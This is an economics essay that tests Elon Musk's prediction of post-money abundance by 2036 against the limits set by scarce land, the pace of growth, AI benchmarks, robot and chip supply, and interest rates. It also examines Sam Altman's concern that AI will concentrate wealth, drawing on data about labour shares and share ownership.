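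This dispute is about tasks, however. Even if robots learn to do every task in a hospital, a city will still have a limited amount of seafront land.

### What happens when half of spending becomes 99% cheaper?

How much cheaper life becomes depends on what people still have to buy. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a month, half on goods that robots will make and half on everything else. Robot-made goods then become 99% cheaper, while other prices stay fixed relative to the household's income. The same purchases would now cost $5 for the robot-made goods and $500 for the rest, about half the original total.

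It can do better by buying more of what has become cheap. How much better depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. Two brands of butter have a high elasticity because most shoppers will take whichever is cheaper. Food and housing have a low one because people need both. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% fall in a good's relative price raises the amount people buy, relative to other goods, by about 0.5%.

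Economists often assume that the elasticity is the same at all prices. Call it σ, and let s be the share of spending that goes on the automated good at the start and p its new price as a fraction of the old one. Then:

Cost of living, as a fraction of the old one = [s × p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

New share of spending on the automated good = s × p^(1−σ) ÷ [s × p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]

Here s is 0.5, p is 0.01 and σ is 0.5, so p^(1−σ) is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. The expression in square brackets is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Squaring it gives about 0.30, so the household needs about $300 to live as well as it used to on $1,000. Its cost of living has fallen by about 70%, even though the automated good's price has fallen by 99%. The automated good's share of spending is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%.

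If the household still spends $1,000, it pays $91 for 18 times as many robot-made goods as before, and $909 for everything else. It is much better off, but nearly all of its budget now goes on things the robots didn't make cheaper. Even if robot-made goods were free, its cost of living would fall by only 75%.

The result changes a great deal with the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Automated good's share of spending afterwards | Fall in the cost of living |
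|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% |

Musk's prediction requires an elasticity above 1. People would then readily replace scarce things with cheap ones, and the cost of living would approach zero along with the price of robot-made goods. Nobody knows what the elasticity would be in such an economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies that mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, but those studies measured how easily businesses replace workers with machines. Consumers choosing between a robot-built sofa and a sea view may behave quite differently.

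The example also favors Musk by assuming that someone can supply the household with 1.8 times as much of everything else. If everything else is instead land, its quantity is fixed, and every household is in the same position, they all try to rent more land, and rents rise until demand matches the fixed supply. With total spending unchanged and an elasticity of 0.5, rents rise by 86% and the cost of living falls by only 46%. Landowners receive the extra rent.

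When the supply of everything else is fixed like this, even unlimited amounts of the automated good can multiply living standards only by [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)). If s is 0.5, living standards double at an elasticity of 0.5 but rise by just 19% at an elasticity of 0.2. According to Conversable Economist, Jones also calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. His figure may well be too low, but it shows how little abundance in half the economy can raise output if people and businesses can't easily do without the other half.

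### What households pay for now

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). Housing took 33.9% of that, transport 16.5%, food 13.0%, personal insurance and pensions 12.4%, health care 7.9% and education 1.9%. The figures for health care and education look low because employers and governments pay for much of both. When all payers are counted, health care accounts for nearly a fifth of spending in the US economy, according to Neufeld (2026) in *Charted*.

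Prices of these things have moved very differently. The table below shows Neufeld's figures for price changes from 2000 to September 2025. The weights, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), show how much each item counts in the official consumer price index.

| Item | Price change, 2000–2025 | Weight in the index, September 2026 |
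|---|---|---|
| Televisions | −98% | 0.1% |
| Computer software | −75% | 0.03% |
| Clothing | +2% | 2.5% |
| Housing | +111% | 35.2% (shelter only) |
| Medical care | +129% | 8.2% |
| College tuition and fees | +196% | 1.3% |
| Hospital services | +275% | 2.2% |
| All items | +92% | 100% |

Televisions come close to the example above, since their price has fallen by about 99% relative to the average of all items. They now make up 0.1% of the index. The price of computers fell by 96% between December 1997 and August 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and they now make up 0.3%. Getting televisions and computers free would hardly change a household's monthly budget.

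Statisticians count better quality as a lower price, so a television that costs the same as last year's but has a much better screen shows up as cheaper in these figures. Nobody can buy a new set for 2% of what one cost in 2000. For medical care, the figures may instead overstate price increases. Our World in Data's *Price changes in consumer goods and services in the United States* notes that the index doesn't adjust medical care for quality, and that some treatments have become cheaper when quality is taken into account.

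Housing is also a weaker example than people often assume. Its price rose 111% in 25 years while prices in general rose 92%, so its relative price rose only about 10%, though this national average doesn't show what happened in the most popular cities. The relative price of college rose by about half, and that of hospital services nearly doubled. Baumol would predict these increases because both services depend heavily on skilled labour. But Neufeld also blames mergers between providers and cuts in state funding for colleges, neither of which robots would necessarily fix.

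### What abundance could still make cheaper

Musk's best reply is that hospitals and colleges are expensive mainly because of the people who work in them. If AI can diagnose and teach, and robots can nurse, most of that cost could disappear. Past prices would then be a poor guide to future ones, since they come from a time when machines couldn't do those jobs. The same applies to child care, though parents may be slower to accept robots there.

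He also has a decent case on housing. Robots could make the materials and construction work that go into a home much cheaper, and a tower provides many homes on one plot. Where local rules forbid towers, the shortage is political, and cheap construction alone won't end it.

Faster transport would help as well. Someone who will travel for half an hour at 40 kilometres an hour can live anywhere within 20 kilometres of the city centre. At 80 kilometres an hour, the distance doubles and the area within reach quadruples. A driverless car could have a similar effect without going any faster, because passengers who can sleep or watch a film may put up with a longer trip. Knoll, Schularick and Steger found that house prices barely rose faster than other prices between 1870 and the middle of the 20th century, and they suggest that railways and other cheap transport helped hold prices down by opening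 up new land.

If work becomes optional, people will also have less reason to live near jobs. Much of the rent on a flat in London or New York pays for access to employers. A tenant who no longer needed that access could move to a pleasant town where land is cheap. Some places would stay expensive for their beauty or the people who live there, but far fewer people might feel they had to pay to live in them.

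Virtual goods could satisfy some of the remaining wants, since a computer can give a million people the same view of the sea. But people have recreated scarcity in virtual worlds too. In November 2021 a Canadian company, Tokens.com, paid about $2.4 million for land in Decentraland, a virtual world whose creators had limited the number of plots. The creators could have added more at almost no cost, but buyers wanted a good location among other users.

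Virtual worlds may still make competition for status easier to bear, because there can be so many of them. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's self-esteem suffers less when a society ranks its members in many different ways, since more of them can do well at something. The best player in a group of fifty friends enjoys real status without outbidding anyone. If enough people come to prefer that kind of status to a seafront house, they will have less use for money, even though seafront houses will be as scarce as ever.

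## Could that much abundance arrive by 2036?

In his interview with The Economist, Musk supposed that the output of goods and services might rise by "a thousand percent" when explaining why cheques from the Treasury need not cause inflation. He gave no date for that increase, but he expected abundance by 2036, and a thousand percent is modest for a "quasi-infinite economy", so it is a fair figure to test.

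A rise of 1,000% means eleven times today's output. To reach that in ten years, an economy would have to grow by about 27% a year.

| Growth a year | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 | A good decade in a rich country |
| 4.3% | 1.5 | The United States in the third quarter of 2026 |
| 10% | 2.6 | China in its fastest decades |
| 19% | 5.7 | The United States in 1942, its fastest year on record |
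| 27% | 11 | No large economy has kept this up for a decade |

The 4.3% comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). It is an annual rate for a single quarter, up from 2.2% the quarter before. When the first estimate came out, Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics credited a "rampant AI boom", according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), and he expects growth to rely increasingly on investment. A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not its chips later make groceries cheaper. So the strong quarter is better evidence of spending on AI than of anything AI has produced.

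Output per hour worked is a better guide. In the United States it rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI may account for some of the improvement, though almost three years of the period came before ChatGPT appeared. Ten years at 2.2% would raise output per hour by about a quarter.

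Growth doesn't have to speed up immediately, but each year of ordinary growth raises the rate needed later. If output grows by 3% a year until 2031, it then has to grow by 57% a year to reach eleven times today's level by 2036.

Even an elevenfold increase in output might not be enough for Musk's prediction to come true. The world produces about $25,000 worth of goods and services per person each year, adjusted for price differences between countries. Eleven times that is $275,000, roughly three times the current American average. Many Americans already live on that much and still care what a house costs.

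However, food and clothes could become nearly free with much less growth. GDP could also miss part of the change, because it counts goods at their prices, so free goods add nothing to it. The 27% is therefore a test of Musk's larger claim that machines will make more than anyone could consume.

### What AI can already do at a computer

Musk told Beddoes that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Nobody has a measure of that, but there are good measures of how much computer work AI can do, and they are rising very fast.

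METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that METR expects it to complete half the time. The model itself usually finishes much sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, time horizons would reach a full human working year by the autumn of 2028.

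That would not mean that AI could do any job for a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published before the latest update, explains that the tasks are self-contained, require no knowledge of a particular workplace, and usually have answers a computer can check. A long horizon is therefore closer to what a new hire could do than to what an experienced employee does. METR's latest tests include some work that calls for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. Yet newer models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

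The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from projects that freelancers completed for real clients, including animated videos, architectural plans and small games. AI agents get the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

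Progress inside AI companies looks slower, though still fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

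The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such company data to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. He calculates that agents with an 80% success rate can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. That gap equals only five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's pace. But Naam also finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied. Four months is too short a period to tell whether the gap will keep widening.

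AI could also speed up its own development. METR found that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

All this supports Musk's view that AI will soon be able to do most work that people do at a computer. It supports his date much less, because abundance also requires physical work. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, for example, but an agent with a perfect score would only produce excellent plans, and the houses would still have to be built.

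### Robots, electricity and chips

Musk agrees that software is not enough. He told The Economist that AI is "still somewhat confined to the digital realm," and he didn't dispute it when Beddoes said that humanoid robots couldn't yet do assembly work.

Humanoid robots are also scarce. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, most of them by Chinese companies. AgiBot shipped about 5,200 and Unitree about 4,200, many of which went to laboratories, schools and shows. Omdia put Tesla's total at about 150, although Musk had hoped to build 5,000 of its Optimus robots that year. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing significant work in Tesla's factories.

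If robot shipments doubled every year from 2025, makers would ship about 27 million in 2036, or nearly one for every three cars the world builds now. If shipments tripled every year, they would ship 2.3 billion. We can't tell from a year or two of sales data which path is more likely. But the world has about 3.6 billion workers, so shipments would have to grow at closer to the tripling rate for robots to replace most human labour by 2036.

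Robots don't have to look human. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and driverless cars are robots too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics tests, so better software may make existing machines more useful.

Producing eleven times as much would also take five and a half times as much electricity as today, even if each unit of output needed only half as much. Supply would have to grow by 19% a year for ten years. World demand grew by about 4% in 2024. Musk told Beddoes that China already generates more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined.

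The data centres Musk wants to put in space depend on SpaceX's Starship rocket, which he intends to launch more than once an hour. These data centres might relieve the shortage of power for AI, but a steelworks or a robot factory would still need electricity on the ground.

Chip production takes a long time to expand because the factories are so complicated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC broke ground on its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Memory chips have also been in short supply. SK Hynix, a leading maker, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. A plant ordered in 2030 may not produce its first chips until 2033 or 2034, leaving little time before Musk's date.

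Musk has shown that some construction can go much faster than the industry expects. In 2024 his AI company installed 100,000 chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days. But it used an existing building and chips that other companies had already made. It also brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. Buyers who ordered large gas turbines in 2025 faced waits of several years.

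### Could robots build the robots?

Musk's best answer to these limits is the loop he described to Kamath, in which robots mine the materials and build more robots. Altman made much the same argument in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that people might have to make the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, but that progress would be very different once those robots could run the supply chain and build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

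Buildings, machines and other capital in a rich country are worth about three years of its output. Suppose robots did all the work and the country invested everything it produced in more capital. Each year's output would add a third to the capital stock while about 5% wore out, so by this rough calculation the economy would grow by about 28% a year. That is close to the 27% a year needed to grow by a thousand percent in ten years, but it would leave nothing for people to consume. If they consumed half of the output, growth would fall to about 12% a year and output would triple in ten years.

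Robots could do better than that. Much of today's capital is housing, which robots don't need, and better technology would let each machine produce more. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. They think much faster doubling is possible later, if machines can build things at the molecular scale.

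A robot economy that doubled every year would be 1,024 times as large after ten years. If it started with 1% of today's output, it would end up around ten times as large as the whole economy is now. But it would have to start immediately, and no such loop exists yet. If it started in 2030, it would have six doublings before 2036 and would need to begin with about 16% of today's output to reach the same size.

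Davidson and Hadshar also argue that AI could increase physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over, by telling human workers exactly what to do. This would greatly strengthen Musk's case, since abundance wouldn't have to wait for robots. War production is the best precedent. American factories made about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, roughly sixteen times as many as in 1940, and many of the workers had never built an aircraft before. Yet the whole economy never grew by more than 19% in a year, because the aircraft industry took people and materials from elsewhere. Car makers, for example, stopped producing cars for civilians in 1942. AI could make a few industries grow that fast, but expanding every industry at once is much harder, especially if some essential task remains slow.

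### What economists and AI researchers expect

Most economists expect far less than 27%. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that generative AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Both figures are total increases, not annual ones. They are based on which existing tasks AI might help with and how much money it might save, so they leave out robots that build robots and AI that makes discoveries. Acemoglu's estimate looks especially dated because AI can do much more now than when he made it.

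Ezra Karger and colleagues tried to deal with that problem in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They asked economists, AI experts and people with a strong record in forecasting competitions to predict American economic growth, and the typical forecast was around 2.5% a year. Even if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists typically expected growth of only about 4%.

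Ignorance of AI probably doesn't explain that answer, because the question told them to assume rapid progress. They may have expected slow adoption, regulation and the remaining difficult tasks to limit growth. Or they may have relied too much on past growth rates, since almost nobody alive has seen a rich country grow by 10% a year in peacetime. Four per cent seems low if machines can do most physical work.

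In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The researchers gave the first a 50% chance of happening by 2047, but the second a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording affected their answers at least as much as any knowledge of AI did.

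People who specialise in forecasting AI now expect much faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how several of them shortened their timelines in November 2026 after METR's findings about Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI will be able to automate all AI research in 2027.

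These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and some people who make them would probably also expect explosive growth. But the forecasts provide little direct evidence about how long it takes to open a copper mine. An AI that was much better than people at engineering could shorten that time considerably, but it would still have to get permission, move the rock and wait for equipment from factories.

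### What interest rates should show

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations are worth checking too. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed doing this by looking at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, in a January 2023 essay that they developed into the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argued that these rates would be high if investors expected AI to make everyone much richer.

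Suppose a teacher expects to be eleven times richer in 2036. She has little reason to save now, because an extra $1,000 will mean far less to her then. She may even want to borrow against her future wealth. If most people think like her, many will want to borrow and few will want to lend, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

Economists often write this as:

Real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

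Impatience is the extra return people want for waiting, and γ measures how quickly additional spending loses value as people get richer. With impatience of 1% and γ equal to 1, expected growth of 27% a year implies a real interest rate of about 28%. A lender would then want about $12,000 in 2036, at today's prices, for each $1,000 lent now, and no repayment would be large enough if money won't matter by then.

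Actual rates are far lower. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds stayed around 2% through most of 2024 and 2025, enough to turn $1,000 into about $1,220 over ten years. The Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026). But the Fed was fighting 3.6% inflation, so the rise is very weak evidence about expected growth in the 2030s.

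Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that the test also applies to disaster. People who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save either, so low rates suggest that investors expect neither abundance nor disaster soon.

The formula often gets the level of interest rates wrong. It predicts about 4% for ordinary growth of 3%, and rates also depend on government debt, ageing populations and many other factors. These problems can't explain a gap as large as the one between 2% and 28%, but a rise of one or two percentage points could have many causes.

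The formula also assumes that lenders expect to share in the growth. If workers think AI will take their jobs while its owners get rich, they may save more, which pushes rates down. Rates could then be low even with very fast growth. People might also want to save for 2036 if they expected it to offer something entirely new, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life.

Investors may be wrong. Anyone who thinks so can try to profit by borrowing at today's low rates, but most people can't borrow much for ten years without collateral, and a fund that bets against bonds may lose its clients long before it is proved right. So a small group with better information might not move the market much. The test is good evidence that most investors don't expect the 2036 Musk predicts, but weaker evidence that they are right, especially if they know little about AI.

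### How good are Musk and Altman at dates?

Musk is famous for missing deadlines. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla launched its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small number of cars in Austin, each with an employee inside. In 2017 he aimed to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022, but SpaceX sent none that year.

He has also done things many people thought he couldn't. In 2014, when Tesla was making about 35,000 cars a year, it planned to reach 500,000 a year by 2020. Musk later moved the deadline up to 2018 and missed it, but Tesla built just over 500,000 cars in 2020. In 2017 he promised South Australia a giant battery within 100 days of signing the contract, or it would be free, and Tesla delivered it on time.

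The battery used technology that Tesla already had, while the robotaxis and the Mars ships needed technology that didn't exist yet. His prediction about 2036 is much more like the robotaxi and Mars predictions.

His forecast of when AI will surpass all of humanity has slipped as well. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In July 2026 he told The Economist that it might happen in around five years, or around 2031. Both dates were guesses, and AI is improving so quickly that either could still prove right.

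Altman's forecasts have been more cautious and, on software, quite good. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he wrote that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and they do. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected 2026 to bring systems that could come up with new insights. By November, Anthropic had reported that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Altman's forecast was about AI in general, so a competitor's result counts toward it.

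He has less to show on physical technology. Helion, a fusion company whose board he chaired, planned to demonstrate net electricity in 2024 but did not. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicts that robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027. A few useful robots might be enough to fulfill that prediction, which would leave nine years for their numbers to grow before Musk's deadline.

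In September 2024 Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Three thousand days from then is December 2032. He may therefore expect superintelligence before 2036 and still think money will matter. If so, his disagreement with Musk can't be only about how fast AI will improve.

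## Would AI spread wealth or concentrate it?

Altman named only one danger to TMZ, the concentration of wealth and power. He didn't explain how AI would cause it, but economists have argued about machines and workers for two centuries. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recalls that David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery was no threat to workers, but had changed his mind by 1821.

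### How income could move from workers to owners

Until now, most machines have needed people. A workshop with ten carpenters gains little from an eleventh hammer, so owners who keep buying hammers soon run short of carpenters and have to pay more to attract them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses the example of hammers to argue that the growth of capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets) has generally raised wages and lowered the return on each machine.

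A robot that can use a hammer without a carpenter changes this. The eleventh robot builds as much as the tenth, so owners can keep adding robots without hiring anyone, and wages no longer rise as capital grows. If a robot can do an hour of the carpenter's work for $5, few customers will pay him more than that, and that limit falls as robots get cheaper. The money customers pay for the robot's work goes to its owner.

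How far income shifts depends on the elasticity of substitution, in this case between capital and workers. If the elasticity σ is constant and capital per worker grows to g times its old level, then:

New ratio of owners' income to wages = old ratio × g^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital receive 40%. Now suppose capital grows tenfold while the number of workers and the technology stay the same.

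| Elasticity of substitution | Output (before = 1) | Owners' share of income | Total wages (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 68% | 1.9 |
| Perfect substitutes | 4.6 | 87% | 1.0 |

When the elasticity is below 1, capital owners' share of income shrinks as they accumulate more capital. Most estimates for the American economy are below 1, according to a review of 2,419 estimates that Trammell and Patel cite. They expect advanced AI and robots to push the elasticity above 1, which seems likely if machines can work without people.

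Wages don't fall in any row of the table. Even when robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages only stop growing, while the economy becomes almost five times as large. Total wages would fall only if something else happened, such as the invention of a machine that does many people's jobs for less than they earn now.

### When output triples and wages halve

Suppose such machines arrive in an economy that produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. Output triples to 300, but the labour share falls to 10%, so total wages halve to 30. Owners' income rises from 40 to 270. At that share, wage earners as a group gain only if output passes 600, because 10% of 600 is the 60 they started with.

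Cheaper goods don't make up for the fall in wages, because the output figures already account for price changes. Wages of 30 buy half as much as wages of 60 did.

Total wages rise if output grows by a larger factor than workers' share of it shrinks. American workers now receive about 53% of what businesses produce. With ordinary growth of 3% a year for ten years, that share could drop to 39% before total wages fell. If output rose by the thousand percent Musk mentioned, the share could drop to just under 5%.

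So workers have less to fear from Musk's extreme abundance than from a moderate version. The worst case for them is a machine that replaces many people but adds little to output. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and supermarket self-checkout is a familiar example.

Totals also don't show who gets what. Imagine that the economy consists of ten people who each earn 6 in wages, and that one of them also owns all the capital. Her income is 46 and the others get 6 each. After the change she gets 273 and they get 3 each, so her income is 91 times theirs instead of about eight times. Anyone who loses their job and owns nothing has no income, however much output grows.

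Giving the other nine their old incomes back would take only 27, a tenth of the owner's income from capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) likewise argues that a "small sliver" of the extra output could compensate workers. But the nine neighbours can't earn the 27 by working, and the market doesn't oblige the owner to hand it over. Someone would have to decide to share, through cash payments, shared ownership or some other arrangement. That is a fairly precise way to read Altman's remark that AI won't "magically" solve inequality, whether or not he had it in mind.

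### Would workers become poorer or only fall behind?

Restrepo, who teaches at Yale, thinks workers as a group would fall behind without becoming poorer. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Workers can still earn money there, because computing power is never free and a person who does a job saves some of it for other uses. For work that AI also does, the wage settles at:

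Wage = value of one unit of computing power × units needed to do the same work

If replacing a translator for an hour takes 1,000 units of computing power and each is worth 2 cents, she earns $20 an hour, however large the economy becomes. Only people may do some jobs, such as live performance, but those jobs pay even less than the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, since otherwise it would be worth automating them. Because computing power can keep growing while the number of workers is limited, labour's share of income eventually approaches zero.

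Restrepo argues that total wages won't fall, starting with a thought experiment in which some workers move to a zone without AI and produce things exactly as they did before. They could earn their old wages there, so employers in a competitive economy have to pay workers at least that much on average to keep them. If he is right, wages could not halve as they did in the example above.

However, as Restrepo acknowledges, this works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy. A farmer can't simply go back to farming if a solar farm can pay ten times as much for the field. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would rise even without that expansion, though tenants could still be worse off if their rent rose more than their wages.

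His result is also about the distant future. He cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 calculations a second and that all the world's computers together manage about 10^21. By that measure, the world's 3.6 billion workers have about 36,000 times as much computing power as its machines. Machine capacity would have to double about 15 times before Restrepo's upper limit on the labour share fell to 50%. The calculation is crude because AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, and the figure for computers is a few years old. Still, better software alone would not bring the labour share close to zero by 2036.

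Some workers can still fare badly before then. If computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects gradual change that gives people time to move to other tasks. If new software is the limit, he expects sudden jumps. Translators might lose most of their income in a year, while electricians earn more than ever because machines still can't do their work.

The speed of automation matters too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and the growth of capital. If automation is fast enough, wages stop growing and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If it is somewhat slower, wages keep rising and labour's share can even approach 100%, because the remaining human tasks become so expensive that they take nearly all spending (an effect known as Baumol's cost disease).

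Physical work may be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that machines find walking and grasping harder than many things people consider difficult. The paper finds that workers could keep a stable share of income if some physical tasks remain impossible to automate. If those tasks are only very expensive to automate, they are eventually automated too as computing power grows. Over ten years, the distinction may make little difference to workers such as plumbers.

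In *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), International Monetary Fund economists Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli studied the nearer future, using household data and a model of which tasks AI might take over. They found that AI could reduce wage inequality because it threatens well-paid office work more than earlier machines did. But well-paid office workers also own more assets, so higher returns on capital could make wealth more unequal at the same time. Altman spoke of wealth inequality, so a fall in wage inequality wouldn't prove him wrong.

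*Gen-AI* (2024), an earlier IMF study, estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries and 26% in low-income ones. That spares poor countries some disruption, but it doesn't mean they will catch up. Trammell and Patel point out that poor countries have grown quickly by combining cheap labour with imported machines and know-how. Cheap labour is no longer an advantage if robots can do the work anywhere.

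### Who owns the machines now?

American workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

American workers' pay hasn't fallen so far, even though their share of economic output has. Over the past year, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.1%.

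AI can't explain most of the decline since 2000, because much of it happened long before ChatGPT. Economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of large companies that employ few people. An analyst told Fortune (2026) in January that automation was behind the falling share. That may be right, but the figures alone can't separate automation's effect from that of the other causes.

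A falling labour share would matter less if workers also owned companies, but few own much. In the third quarter of 2025 the richest 1% of American households held $28.3 trillion of company shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The next 9% held $20.9 trillion, by the Federal Reserve's count. Together with the percentages in the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), these amounts imply the following split:

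| Households, ranked by wealth | Portion of shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 12% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 0.1% of households held almost a quarter of shares, worth $13.3 trillion. The 40% of households just above the midpoint held 21% of shares in 2002 and hold less than 12% now. These figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, so they understate what the middle groups own, and some of the drop may reflect a move into those plans.

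Stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The richest 1% owned 31.7% of all American wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about as much as the bottom 90% owned and the highest share since 1989, according to CBS News.

Poorer households that own anything often own a home. Trammell and Patel think a home is close to the worst asset to hold when machines take over production, because an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or chips. A flat in the centre of a popular city might do better, since the land is scarce, but few people in the poorer half own one. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

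Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, incomes would become as unequal as wealth, with a Gini of about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

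### Fortunes made from AI

Musk's fortune reached about $1.45 trillion on 16 June 2026, shortly after SpaceX listed its shares. By 23 July, the day The Economist's interview went online, it had dropped to $738 billion, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says 'Money Won't Matter' in 2036*. Investors value SpaceX and Tesla partly for what they might do with AI and robots, though SpaceX also launches rockets and Tesla still earns most of its money from cars.

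Nobody else received the $700 billion that Musk lost. Much of his fortune depended on investors' expectations of future profits, and those expectations fell. A stock market crash could therefore make wealth look much more equal by 2036 even if AI had spread none of it, so a smaller Musk fortune would be poor evidence against Altman.

AI has made other people besides Musk very rich. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, became one of the ten richest people in the world, and Forbes counted all seven founders of Anthropic as billionaires in 2025. These fortunes came almost entirely from owning companies early rather than from wages.

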